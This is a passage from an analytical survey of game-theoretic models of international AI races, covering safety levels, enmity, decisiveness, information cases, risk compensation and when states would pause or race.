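Suppose the two states are equally capable, know it, and both choose a safety level s. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, which is how steeply the logistic formula climbs when the race is even. Each extra victory is worth es, as in the Armstrong model. But the state would have won half the time anyway, and those victories are now riskier, which costs it ε/2. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives:

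s = 2/(me)

At an enmity of 0.9, both states choose full safety when m is about 2.2 or less. They choose a safety level of 0.22 when m is 10 and 0.04 when m is 50. Equal rivals are more careful when luck matters more, because cutting safety then adds few victories but makes every victory more dangerous.

Luck can have the opposite effect when one state is far ahead. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9 higher than the laggard's, again with an enmity of 0.9. If m is very large, the leader can be fully safe and still be certain to win, so there is no risk. If m is 10, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.90 and the laggard 0.20. The laggard wins 11 percent of the time, and the total risk of disaster is 18 percent. If m is 4, the leader is fully safe, but the laggard wins 22 percent of the time and the risk is 13 percent. The risk in a lopsided race is therefore highest at an intermediate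 level of luck.

### The three information cases

As in the Armstrong model, the states may know no capabilities, only their own, or both. Let F(x) be the chance that a state with capability x beats a randomly chosen rival that is equally careful. When no capabilities are known, both states choose:

s = μ / (2e[F(μ) − F(0)])

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. The part in square brackets is how much more often the strongest possible state would win than the weakest. It is close to 0 when luck decides the race and approaches 1 as m grows, so safety falls as the race becomes more decisive. When m is very large, the formula becomes μ/(2e), which is the Armstrong result for two teams.

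A state that knows only its own capability x chooses:

s(x) = (the integral of F(c)^e from −∞ to x) / F(x)^e

again with a maximum of 1. As before, stronger states choose higher safety levels.

When both capabilities are public, no simple formula exists for a finite m, but Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that there is always exactly one equilibrium in which neither state randomises. The Armstrong model, awkwardly, can have several equilibria in this case. As m grows, the leader's safety level approaches its level in the safest of the Armstrong equilibria.

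The main example in the article sets μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9. The formulas, and a numerical solution of the public case, give these risks of disaster:

| | m = 4 | m = 10 | Very large m |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capability known | 0 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Only own capability known | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Both capabilities known | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that in the first two cases the risk rises with m, unless the risk is zero. For public capabilities, they prove only that the risk is higher when m is very large than when it is close to 0. In their simulations of that case, the risk climbs steeply and then falls slightly once m is above about 20. The fall comes from lopsided races, where a little luck gives a laggard that neglects safety a chance of winning.

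### Is public knowledge safer than private knowledge?

Armstrong and colleagues found that making capabilities public can raise the risk when enmity is high. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, this holds only if the race is also highly decisive. In their example, private knowledge is more dangerous than public knowledge until m reaches about 6, after which the order reverses.

Their explanation is that states compete less when public knowledge shows they are far apart, and cut safety sharply when it shows they are close. As m falls, close rivals gain less from each cut and quickly become more careful. A weak state that doesn't know its rival's capability adjusts more slowly. It still expects to be behind, so it keeps taking risks, and it wins more often because luck now matters more in the race.

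For very large m, the article also gives a condition for public knowledge to be the more dangerous, but the printed version seems to contain a misprint. When μ is at least 1 + e, the Armstrong formulas for two teams simplify to:

private risk = (1 + e)² / (3μ²)

public risk = e/μ − e² / (3μ²)

The public risk is therefore higher when μ is greater than ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e). The article prints (1 + e)³ instead of (1 + e)². With an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 2.5, the printed condition implies that private knowledge is more dangerous, but the private risk is 19 percent and the public risk is 32 percent. In the main example, μ is less than 1 + e, so a different private formula applies, and the two risks are almost exactly equal when m is very large.

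A more serious problem affects the private case at ordinary values of m. F(x) is a state's chance of winning against an equally careful rival, but the formula for s(x) uses it as the state's chance of winning in equilibrium. In equilibrium, stronger states are more careful, so they lead by less in performance than in capability. Suppose m is 4 and one state leads by 1 in capability. Against an equally careful rival, it would win 98 percent of the time. If its safety level is 0.5 higher than its rival's, its performance lead falls to 0.5 and it wins 88 percent of the time.

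This makes no difference when m is very large, because then only the order of the two states matters. At lower values, the formula overstates how decisive the race is and therefore the private risk. Solving the private case numerically with the states' actual performance gives a risk of about 23 percent when m is 4, compared with 36 percent from the formula and 31 percent under public knowledge. When m is 10, the private risk is about 44 percent and the public risk 52 percent.

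With this correction, private knowledge is safer than public knowledge at both values, so the example no longer shows the ranking changing as the race becomes less decisive. Risk under private knowledge still rises with m, and risk is still lowest when states know no capabilities. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge at low enmity, as in the Armstrong model. But the case for revealing capabilities early in a race, when progress is uncertain, and hiding them near the end is weaker than the article suggests.

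*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that see their rivals' internal capabilities only after a delay, because each company has better systems than it has released. A state in that position knows how capable its rival was some months ago, which is somewhere between the private and public cases.

### When the loser's precautions also matter

So far only the winner can cause a disaster. But a race often involves a series of dangerous tests, and the eventual loser may carry out some of them. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore extend the model so that the chance of avoiding disaster is:

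γ × (winner's safety level) + (1 − γ) × (loser's safety level)

The weight γ is between 0.5 and 1. At 1 the loser's precautions don't matter, and at 0.5 they matter as much as the winner's.

The risk rises as γ falls, for two reasons. A lower γ gives more weight to the loser, which is usually the weaker state, and weaker states tend to take fewer precautions. Each state also keeps less of the benefit of its own care, so safety becomes a public good that both sides are tempted to leave to the other.

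When neither state knows any capabilities, each wins half of the races on average. With γ at 1, a state's precautions matter only in the races it wins, so an extra unit of safety is worth 0.5 to it. With γ at 0.5, the same unit counts for half as much but in every race. It is worth 0.25 through the races the state wins and 0.025 through those it loses, because at an enmity of 0.9 the state values making its rival's victory safer only a tenth as much as making its own safer. The total incentive to add safety falls from 0.5 to 0.275, while the temptation to cut it stays the same.

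The extension multiplies the safety level in this case by 1 − e(1 − γ), then caps the result at 1. In the main example, with m at 4, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 raises the risk from zero to 42 percent. When m is very large, the same change raises it from 20 to 56 percent. At m = 4, luck alone keeps the states fully safe only if each state keeps the whole benefit of its precautions when it wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues point to a similar pattern in pollution control. They argue that states have cut sulphur emissions far more than nitrogen oxide emissions since 1985 because a state keeps a larger share of the benefit from cutting sulphur.

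The extension probably understates the danger of a second programme, because the two weights always add up to 1. If both states choose a safety level of 0.9, the risk is 10 percent whatever γ is. If each programme had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be 19 percent. The model by Jensen and colleagues avoids this limitation.

### Unequal enmity, regime type and shared knowledge

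The article varies the level of enmity but always keeps it equal for both states. In all three information cases, more enmity reduces safety or leaves it unchanged. The effect is strongest when the race is decisive and the loser's precautions matter. In that case, the risk can approach its maximum even at fairly low enmity.

The same reasoning about gains and losses also applies when the states' enmity is unequal. If two equally capable states have public capabilities and m is 10, each chooses a safety level of 0.40 when both have an enmity of 0.5, and 0.20 when both have an enmity of 1. If one has an enmity of 0.5 and the other 1, the less hostile state chooses 0.29 and the more hostile one 0.25. The less hostile state is therefore much less careful than it would be against a rival with the same enmity as its own, while the more hostile state is slightly more careful.

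Emery-Xu and colleagues get a similar result for regime type. They assume that democracies are more averse to disaster than autocracies, by analogy with research suggesting that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. In the model, autocracies make races more dangerous because they take less care themselves and because democracies cut safety when racing against them. The result depends on the assumption about democracies, which the article does not test for technology races.

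The model does not cover the sharing of technical knowledge. The article uses "safety sharing" to mean the division of responsibility for safety between winner and loser, which γ describes. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest, however, that states could share technology or make payments to keep weak laggards from racing. *The IAEA Solution* models such a bargain, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This kind of pact can sometimes be self-enforcing.

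### A decisive lead and a valuable victory

A government may cut safety because it believes that a small lead will win the race, or that the winner will dominate the loser. In the model, the first belief is about m and the second is about enmity. When President Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the leader in AI would be "the ruler of the world", he was describing the value of winning, and he could have been right even if the race depended mostly on luck.

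Emery-Xu and colleagues write that enmity might be high because the states are already bitter rivals, or because the technology adds so much military power that losing would endanger the loser. Two bitter rivals developing their next fighter jets have little reason to cut corners, because the winner's advantage would be small.

For equal rivals with public capabilities, doubling either m or e halves the safety level, 2/(me). A higher m means that a cut in safety wins more races, and a higher e means that each of those extra victories is worth more. An observer who saw two equal rivals neglecting safety could not tell from that alone whether a belief in a high m or a high e was responsible. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* has the same difficulty when fitting a model of competing AI labs. A given amount of racing determines only the product of the prize and the sensitivity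 of the contest, so the size of the prize has to come from another source.

The distinction matters for policy because a deal to share the benefits of AI lowers enmity but does not change how decisive a small lead is. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress could raise the risk. Better forecasts would address that problem but would not make defeat any less harmful.

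The two beliefs can have opposite effects when one state is far ahead. For the earlier leader with a capability advantage of 0.9, raising m from 10 to a very large value cuts the risk from 18 percent to zero, because the laggard no longer has a chance of winning. But if enmity then rises from 0.9 to 1, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.9 to keep the laggard from overtaking it, and the risk rises to 10 percent.

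Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also separate the two beliefs in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They ask when two states would choose to pause work on superintelligence. Their model uses the same logistic formula, with an uncertainty parameter equal to 1/m and a separate parameter for the winner's advantage. A smaller advantage and moderate uncertainty each make a pause rational under more conditions.

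However, Roussel and colleagues describe their measure as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, while in the formula it determines how often the weaker performer wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues make a similar leap when they suggest estimating m from how confident officials sound about progress. Two governments could be certain that a technology will work and still not know which of them will build it first. Their confidence would then be weak evidence about m, though it might lead them to act as if m were high.

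## The Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model: when the state that is behind takes the risk

In the Armstrong and Emery-Xu models, each side chooses its safety level once. Real governments can also wait until they understand a technology better. Stafford and colleagues model this choice. Two states learn about a dangerous technology as they race, and decide in every period whether to deploy it or keep learning. They find that the state that is behind sometimes takes the greatest risks, and that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. They marked their November 2022 draft as preliminary, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* still cites that version.

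### Learning, waiting and deploying

Each state's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3, and each state knows both its own level and its rival's. Knowledge corresponds to capability in the earlier models. At the end of each period, a state below level 3 moves up one level with probability α.

At level 1, a state can wait or deploy a basic version of the technology. At level 2, it can also deploy an advanced version. Full deployment means using the strongest version the state can build, and partial deployment means using the basic version at level 2.

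A deployment can win the race, cause a shared disaster or fail harmlessly, in which case the race goes on. Full deployment causes a disaster with probability δ0. Partial deployment does so with a smaller probability, δ1, because a state at level 2 has had longer to learn how to use the basic version safely. The basic version fails harmlessly with probability σ1 and the advanced version with a smaller probability, σ2. The remaining probability is the chance of winning, so a state that deploys the basic version wins with probability 1 − σ1 − δ1 at level 2, but only 1 − σ1 − δ0 at level 1.

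If both states deploy in the same period, the one with the stronger version goes first, and its rival gets a turn only if the first attempt fails harmlessly. If the versions are equally strong, a coin toss decides the order. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology, so it runs no risk and wins whenever it gets a turn.

The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 in a disaster. Enmity, e, is between 0 and 1, so disaster is always worse than defeat. These are the payoffs of the Armstrong model with 1 subtracted from each.

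A state might deploy early because its rival could reach level 3 first. Suppose both states are at level 2 and both plan to wait. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects −e/2. If one tries a partial deployment, it causes a disaster with probability δ1 and is back where it started with probability σ1. Otherwise it wins. The attempt is worthwhile if:

e(1 − σ1) > 2δ1

With σ1 at 0.5 and δ1 at 0.05, tied states have no reason to try the basic version unless enmity is above 0.2. If full deployment is also too risky to tempt them, both wait until one masters the technology, and there is no disaster.

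### The frustrated laggard

According to Stafford and colleagues, a state that is behind holds back until it catches up if it is moderately hostile or not very capable, but takes the risk if it is hostile and fairly capable. The settings of one of their charts illustrate why. Full deployment has an 11 percent risk of disaster, and partial deployment has a 1 percent risk. The advanced version fails harmlessly 75 percent of the time, and each state has a 1 percent chance per period of learning more. Suppose also that the basic version fails harmlessly 86 percent of the time.

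A laggard that deploys the basic version then has a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. If it caught up with the leader before deploying the same version, those chances would be 13 percent and 1 percent. But learning is slow, and in the meantime the leader keeps deploying its own, safer basic version.

At an enmity of 0.9, a laggard that waits expects a payoff of about −0.88. Deploying gives it a 3 percent chance of gaining 0.88 (an expected gain of 0.026) and an 11 percent chance of losing a further 0.12 (an expected loss of 0.013). So it deploys, even though disaster is almost four times as likely as victory. At an enmity of 0.5, the expected payoff from waiting is about −0.52. The expected gain from deploying falls to 0.016 and the expected loss rises to 0.053, so the laggard waits.

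Solving the game with these settings shows that the laggard's choice changes at an enmity of about 0.79. At enmities up to about 0.14, both states wait until one of them masters the technology, so there is no risk. Between about 0.2 and 0.79, the risk of disaster over the whole race is about 7 percent, whether one state leads or both are at level 2. At an enmity of 0.9, the risk is still 7 percent for tied states but 41 percent when one is behind.

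A less capable laggard would be safer. If the basic version failed harmlessly 88 percent of the time, the laggard would have only a 1 percent chance of winning. It would then wait even at an enmity of 0.9, and the total risk would be about 8 percent. A laggard deploys roughly when (1 − σ1) times its expected loss from waiting exceeds δ0. Higher enmity can therefore make up for a weaker technology only up to a point, because the expected loss can't exceed 1.

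In the Armstrong model with public capabilities, danger comes from a runner-up close behind the leader. The Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model gives a different result because knowledge in it brings safety as well as strength. A state that catches up no longer has to choose between accepting defeat and using technology it barely understands. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, saw a similar tendency to take risks when behind among people playing a simple race game.

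The large difference between 7 and 41 percent depends on tied states preferring the safer version. In this example, they have little reason to choose the advanced version, which would raise the chance of winning only from 13 to 14 percent. When the advanced version is much more effective, tied states may be nearly as reckless as a laggard.

Other countries could in principle lower the risk by helping a frustrated laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues caution against treating this as a general rule, and think that reducing enmity or dissuading both states from deploying may work better. Partial help could also backfire, because a laggard with no real chance of winning becomes more dangerous as it gains a chance, until it has learned enough to compete safely.

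### Why more enmity never lowers the risk

Enmity affects the risk of disaster only by changing what states choose. If both states kept to the same plans, the risk would be the same at an enmity of 0.1 as at 0.9. Higher enmity makes defeat worse without making victory or disaster any better or worse, so it always favours deploying sooner or using a stronger version. Stafford and colleagues find that where higher enmity has any effect, it raises the risk.

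Stafford, Trager and Dafoe give the example of a new American weapon. Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to build it first, because an American success would do Britain little harm, while Russia might accept much more risk.

The model's other parameters can each raise or lower the risk. When a laggard learns more, it becomes a stronger competitor but can deploy more safely. When the basic version works more often, a leader can end the race sooner, but a laggard may decide it is now worth trying. A safer advanced version does less harm each time a state uses it, but more states may use it.

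A leader may also take more risk because the laggard does. If the leader deploys the advanced version, it gets the first turn and may win before the laggard can cause a disaster. That disaster would harm both states, so the leader has a reason to act first even if it takes on some extra risk itself.

### How a safer technology can make a race more dangerous

People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay that uses AI as its main example, acknowledges that many later studies found little or no such effect. The evidence seems stronger for NASCAR racing, where driving slightly faster can greatly improve a driver's chance of winning.

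Stafford, Trager and Dafoe show how the state that is behind could be the one that takes the risk. In their main example, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. The basic version fails harmlessly 50 percent of the time and the advanced version 5 percent. Partial deployment has a 5 percent risk of disaster, and each state has a 25 percent chance per period of learning more. Enmity is set at 0.3. They then vary δ0, the risk of full deployment.

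When that risk is below about 17 percent, both states deploy the strongest version they have. Just below this threshold, the total risk of disaster is about 18 percent.

Above 17 percent, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits. The leader no longer needs to pre-empt the laggard, so it deploys the safer basic version. The states would still use the advanced version if the laggard caught up, but the total risk falls to about 9 percent.

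Above about 20 percent, even tied states can settle on the basic version. The laggard catching up is then less dangerous for the leader, so the leader waits too. The total risk falls below 4 percent, all of it from the chance that the laggard catches up before the leader masters the technology. In this case a close race is more dangerous, with a risk of 9 percent once the states are tied.

Stafford and colleagues also chart the results for an enmity of 0.6. The pattern is similar, but solving the game puts the two thresholds at about 31 and 34 percent. States that fear defeat more need a stronger reason to hold back. The leader also keeps deploying the basic version even above the second threshold. The total risks, starting with one state ahead, are:

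| Risk of full deployment | Total risk, enmity 0.3 | Total risk, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 19% | 10% | 20% |
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 32% | 4% | 11% |
| 40% | 4% | 8% |

Suppose researchers reduce the risk of full deployment from 25 to 15 percent. At an enmity of 0.6, the total risk falls from 27 to 16 percent, because the states were already using their strongest versions, which are now safer. At an enmity of 0.3, it rises from 4 to 16 percent, because the lower risk leads the states to stop holding back. Even if researchers made full deployment almost as safe as partial deployment, the total risk would still be about 5 percent.

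Lower enmity therefore makes safety research more likely to backfire, though it never makes the race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues think this could happen with fully autonomous weapons. Major powers have held back from fielding them for fear of horrific mistakes, and a modest improvement in safety might persuade governments to use them while serious risks remain.

### How likely is a complete reversal?

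The example has sudden jumps partly because it offers few choices. A state at level 2 can accept a 5 percent risk or the full risk, with nothing in between. If the state could choose from many versions, it would probably move gradually towards the more dangerous ones.

But a safety improvement can also raise the risk when the choice is continuous, and even without a rival. In *Notes on risk compensation*, a single AI lab chooses a level of capability C. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is exp(−C/S), where S is the amount of safety work. A safe outcome is worth C + k to the lab, where k is the value of life without AI, and a catastrophe is worth 0. The lab therefore maximises:

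(C + k) × exp(−C/S)

The lab's best choice of capability is C = S − k, or zero if S is below k. When k = 1, a lab with S = 1 deploys nothing, and survival is certain. If S rises to 2, the lab chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of survival falls to 61 percent. At S = 10, it is 41 percent. When k = 0, meaning that life without AI is as bad as catastrophe, the chance of survival is 37 percent however much safety work anyone does.

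This result assumes that more capability is always useful. Once a lab has little to gain from going further, more safety work mostly reduces the danger. The essay compares this with aviation, where the first safety improvements caused more crashes because they led people to fly. Later improvements made each flight much safer because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a companion model by Stafford, Trager, Dafoe and others, in which companies compete. The model suggests that competition can cancel out the benefit of a safety breakthrough entirely. But risk rises overall only if the breakthrough helps at every level of performance and a particular formula decides the winner, which Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely in practice. A partial loss of the benefit is therefore a safer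 prediction than a complete reversal.

Risk compensation also requires that developers are already holding back because of risk, so that a safety improvement can lead them to hold back less. One commenter on the essay argued that AI developers were not holding back much, in which case safety work would simply help. The slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 weaken that objection.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back safety findings until sharing them would reduce the risk substantially. They also suggest making basic versions of the technology safer, so that states will use those instead of advanced ones. In their main example, this second approach can help or backfire. Suppose enmity is 0.3, the advanced version has a 19 percent risk, and researchers cut the basic version's risk from 5 to 3 percent. Tied states switch from the advanced version to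 the basic one, and the total risk falls from 10 to 5 percent. But if the advanced version has a 25 percent risk, tied states are already using the basic one. The same improvement then leads the state that is ahead to deploy the basic version immediately instead of waiting, and the total risk rises from 3.7 to 4.9 percent.

### The safest equilibrium, with no secrets

The model often has several equilibria, and Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest risk. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.3 and an 18 percent risk of full deployment, the risk in that equilibrium is 9 percent. In another equilibrium, each state uses its strongest version because it expects the other to do the same, and the total risk is 19 percent. States that distrust each other could end up in this riskier equilibrium even though both would prefer the safer one.

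The model also assumes that both states know exactly how much the other has learned and how dangerous each version is. It therefore can't show how the risk changes with what states know about each other, an effect that can be large in the Armstrong and Emery-Xu models. For example, a laggard that has secretly caught up might be willing to act more cautiously while the leader still prepares for it to take a desperate risk.

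In the model, states also can't learn faster by spending more. If they could, and if a large enough lead ended the race, Stafford and colleagues expect that states would cut the most corners around the point where the laggard was about to give up.

Several other assumptions matter less. The main results are similar when even the highest level of knowledge carries some risk. They also hold when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, as when the United States lost more than 15,000 people in aviation accidents at home while rapidly modernising its military aircraft during the Second World War. The leader then no longer needs to pre-empt a disaster caused by its rival, but both states still have a reason to take risks to avoid losing.

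The main model has two states. In an extension to three, a race with one leader and two laggards is safest when enmity is low or the basic version rarely works, and a three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and the basic version works well. Between these extremes, a race with two leaders and one laggard can be safest.

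## Two-country games: when losing control is worse than losing the race

Advocates of racing often argue that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would race even if the other held back. Their critics reply that no sensible government would race alone towards a technology it might lose control of, and that states race only because they expect their rivals to. This reply describes a coordination game, in which each state wants to do what the other does. The game has two Nash equilibria, one where both states hold back and one where both race.

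Two recent models contain both games as special cases. In these models, each country chooses either care or speed, whereas the Armstrong and Emery-Xu models allow any safety level in between.

### The RAND game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when the race to AGI has the same structure.

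In the model, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one, which is faster but neglects risk. Exactly one country builds AGI first and gets A. The other gets B, its benefit from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other is first with probability x, which is less than one half.

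If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c when AGI arrives. This cost covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. It can stand for an expected loss, such as a 10 percent chance of a disaster that would cost 300. A country's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival chooses baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country chooses baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
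| Country accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose the rival chooses the baseline. Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and first place is worth A − B more than second. The gain from speed is therefore:

G = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The price of this gain is c, so the country accelerates if G is greater than c.

Now suppose the rival accelerates. If the country accelerates too, its chance of being first rises from x to 0.5, which is again worth G. The country will incur c whatever it does, so c does not affect its decision, and accelerating is always the better reply.

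The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when G is greater than c, and a coordination game when G is less than c. For example, with invented values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.3 for x, G is 0.2 × 80, or 16. The payoffs at two levels of c are:

| | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerating alone | 66 | 46 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Baseline alone | 34 | 14 |

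When c is 10, a country whose rival is careful can raise its payoff from 60 to 66 by accelerating. When c is 30, accelerating would cut its payoff to 46, so mutual restraint is stable.

G is smaller when the prize for being first is smaller or when haste does less to speed up development. If latecomers could copy AGI so easily that second place was worth more than first, G would be negative and each country would stay careful whatever the other did.

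Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c is. This assumes that one hasty country is enough to cause the full harm c, even if the careful one finishes first. If the countries instead suffer c only when the winner was hasty, as in the Armstrong model, the game in the example is a prisoner's dilemma until c reaches about 23 and a coordination game from there to about 53. Above that, restraint is best whatever the rival does, because a careful country still has a 30 percent chance of finishing first and preventing the disaster.

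### Beliefs about when AGI will arrive

Abraham and colleagues also model a race that lasts for many rounds. In each round, there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive. The countries then collect an interim return, such as the profits from ordinary AI products, and play again. Let g be the return to each country when both are careful, and h the return to a country that accelerates alone. On average, p/(1 − p) rounds of interim returns pass before AGI arrives. If each country must keep the strategy it starts with, mutual restraint is stable when:

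G − c < (p/(1 − p)) × (g − h)

In the example with c at 10, G − c is 6. If AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in each round, careful development must earn at least 6 more per round than hasty development to keep both countries careful. If the chance is 10 percent, an extra 0.67 per round is enough. Abraham and colleagues therefore list AGI being far off among the conditions that make cooperation easier.

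But a distant AGI makes restraint easier only if care is more profitable than haste in the meantime. If haste is more profitable, perhaps because faster releases win customers, a long wait makes restraint harder. When c is 30, the countries would hold back in a single round, but with a 10 percent chance of AGI per round, they would race if haste earned just 1.6 or so more per round than care.

In a further version, the countries can react to each other. Each is careful until the other accelerates, after which both accelerate for good, a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger. If d is the interim return to each country when both accelerate, restraint is stable when:

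c + (p/(1 − p)) × (g − d) > (1 − p)G + p(h − d)

If the interim returns are always the same, the formula simplifies to c > (1 − p)G. A country that cheats keeps its head start for only one round, so it gains G only if AGI arrives in that round. In the example, the value of c needed to deter cheating falls from 16 to 8 if AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, and to 1.6 if the chance is 10 percent. With c at 10, the countries can escape the prisoner's dilemma as long as the chance is below 62.5 percent.

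A round in this version is the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. Frequent inspections shorten the rounds, which reduces the chance that AGI arrives before the rival can react. A government that expects AGI within months, and doubts it could detect a secret programme in that time, faces nearly the same choice as in the one-round game. Belief in an imminent breakthrough can therefore undermine an agreement even if nobody's view of the danger has changed.

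In the model, p stays the same whatever the countries do, so accelerating affects who builds AGI but not when. In reality, a country accelerates to finish sooner. If cheating also made AGI more likely to arrive before the rival could respond, restraint would need a higher c than these formulas give.

### Pausing or racing in the Roussel model

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues model a pause on superintelligence using the same logistic formula as Emery-Xu and colleagues, and also let the two states differ in capability. Each state values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's safe victory at 1 − W, and loss of control at −C. The winner's advantage, W, is between 0 and 1, while C has no upper limit. The uncertainty parameter, σ, is the inverse of decisiveness.

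A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, while one that races has a safety level of 0.85 and adds 0.15 to its performance. If the racing state wins, the risk of disaster is 15 percent. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys, including one in which between 38 and 51 percent of more than 2,700 AI researchers put the chance of such a disaster at 10 percent or higher. But those forecasts concern the arrival of advanced AI as a whole, not the difference in risk between racing and pausing.

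In this model, even if both states pause, one of them eventually wins the race and gets the full prize safely. The model therefore describes slow, careful development better than it describes a permanent ban.

The model has four possible outcomes, depending on its parameters. Both states can pause (Safe Harmony), both can race (Preemption), or the leader can pause while the laggard races (Subversion). In the fourth outcome (Trust), the states face a coordination problem in which each would pause if it trusted the other to do so.

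### The case of equal capability

Suppose the states are equally capable, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. If both pause or both race, each wins half the time. A state that races alone wins 82 percent of the time. Its expected payoffs at three values of C are:

| | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Racing alone | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
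| Pausing alone | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |

When C is 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 3, each state prefers to match its rival's choice to pause or race. When C is 10, pausing is better even if the rival races, because the state that pauses still has an 18 percent chance of winning.

The appendix to the article gives formulas for the points at which a state changes its choice. With equal capabilities, a safety level of s when racing, and b = (1 − s)/σ, a mutual pause is stable when:

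C ≥ (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − exp(−b))/2 − 1

Pausing is the best choice whatever the rival does when:

C ≥ (sW/(1 − s)) × (exp(b) − 1)/2 − 1

With s at 0.85 and σ at 0.1, b is 1.5. The thresholds are:

| | Mutual pause is stable from | Pausing is always best from |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C = 1.59 | C = 8.86 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C = 0.81 | C = 5.91 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C = 0.76 | C = 2.16 |

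Lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 roughly halves how large C must be for a pause to be stable. Two states that put C at 1.2 would race if the winner took everything, but could maintain a pause if the loser kept 30 percent of the value of winning. A larger role for luck also helps, as it does for equal rivals in the Emery-Xu model.

The thresholds also depend on the assumed risk. If racing carried a 5 percent risk instead of 15, and added correspondingly less to performance, a mutual pause at W = 1 and σ = 0.1 would need a C of at least 2.93. Milder racing is more tempting to states in this case because the disaster risk falls by two-thirds, but the lone racer's chance of winning falls only from 82 to 62 percent.

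### A pause that states can erode

Roussel and colleagues say they depart from the Armstrong model by letting loss of control be much worse than defeat. But this is mostly a change of scale. By the earlier formula for enmity, a safe victory worth 1, a defeat worth 1 − W and a disaster worth −C give:

e = W/(1 + C)

Setting C to 3 and W to 1 is therefore the same as setting enmity to 0.25, which the Armstrong model already allows. In the main example, a mutual pause is stable at an enmity of 0.39 or less, and pausing is always best at 0.10 or less.

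The coordination problem arises because each state can only pause or race. If two equal states with public capabilities could choose any safety level, the Emery-Xu formula would give a single equilibrium, with safety at 2σ/e. When C is 3, safety would be 0.8, so each state would accept a 20 percent risk of disaster, even though a mutual pause is stable at the same C in the either-or model. With a free choice of safety level, a full pause would require a C of at least 4, compared with 1.59 in the either-or model.

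A small breach of an agreement is more tempting than a large one. A country that drops from full safety to 0.85 greatly increases the danger, while cutting safety by only 0.01 adds little danger and still wins it a few more races. An agreement would therefore be easier to keep if inspectors could detect small violations, or if the only way to break it were to restart a large project openly.

Roussel and colleagues justify the either-or choice by arguing that governments decide in broad terms. They suggest that future work add an intermediate option, in which states give more attention to safety without halting, and expect that states would choose it only under very specific conditions. The Emery-Xu result, however, suggests that intermediate levels of safety could be common.

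### When only the laggard races

One state can always pause while the other always races only if their capabilities differ, because equal capabilities give them the same thresholds. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than the laggard's, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. The laggard then wins 12 percent of the time if both pause and 38 percent of the time if it alone races.

If C is below 1.35, both states race. Between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader is still more likely to win and doesn't want to add to the risk of disaster, while the laggard has little to lose. The total risk is then about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race. Above 3.56, both pause.

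Trust is unnecessary in that last case, because the leader would pause whatever the laggard did. With these settings, the coordination problem exists only if the lead is below about 0.13. For a larger lead, the outcome depends on whether the laggard fears disaster enough to accept probable defeat. Reassurance from the leader would not help much, but reducing the winner's advantage would. At W = 0.7, the laggard pauses once C reaches 2.19.

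### The case for racing as the dominant choice

The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if each government ranks racing alone best, then mutual restraint, then mutual racing, and restraint alone worst. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, rejects this ranking and quotes two writers who defend racing.

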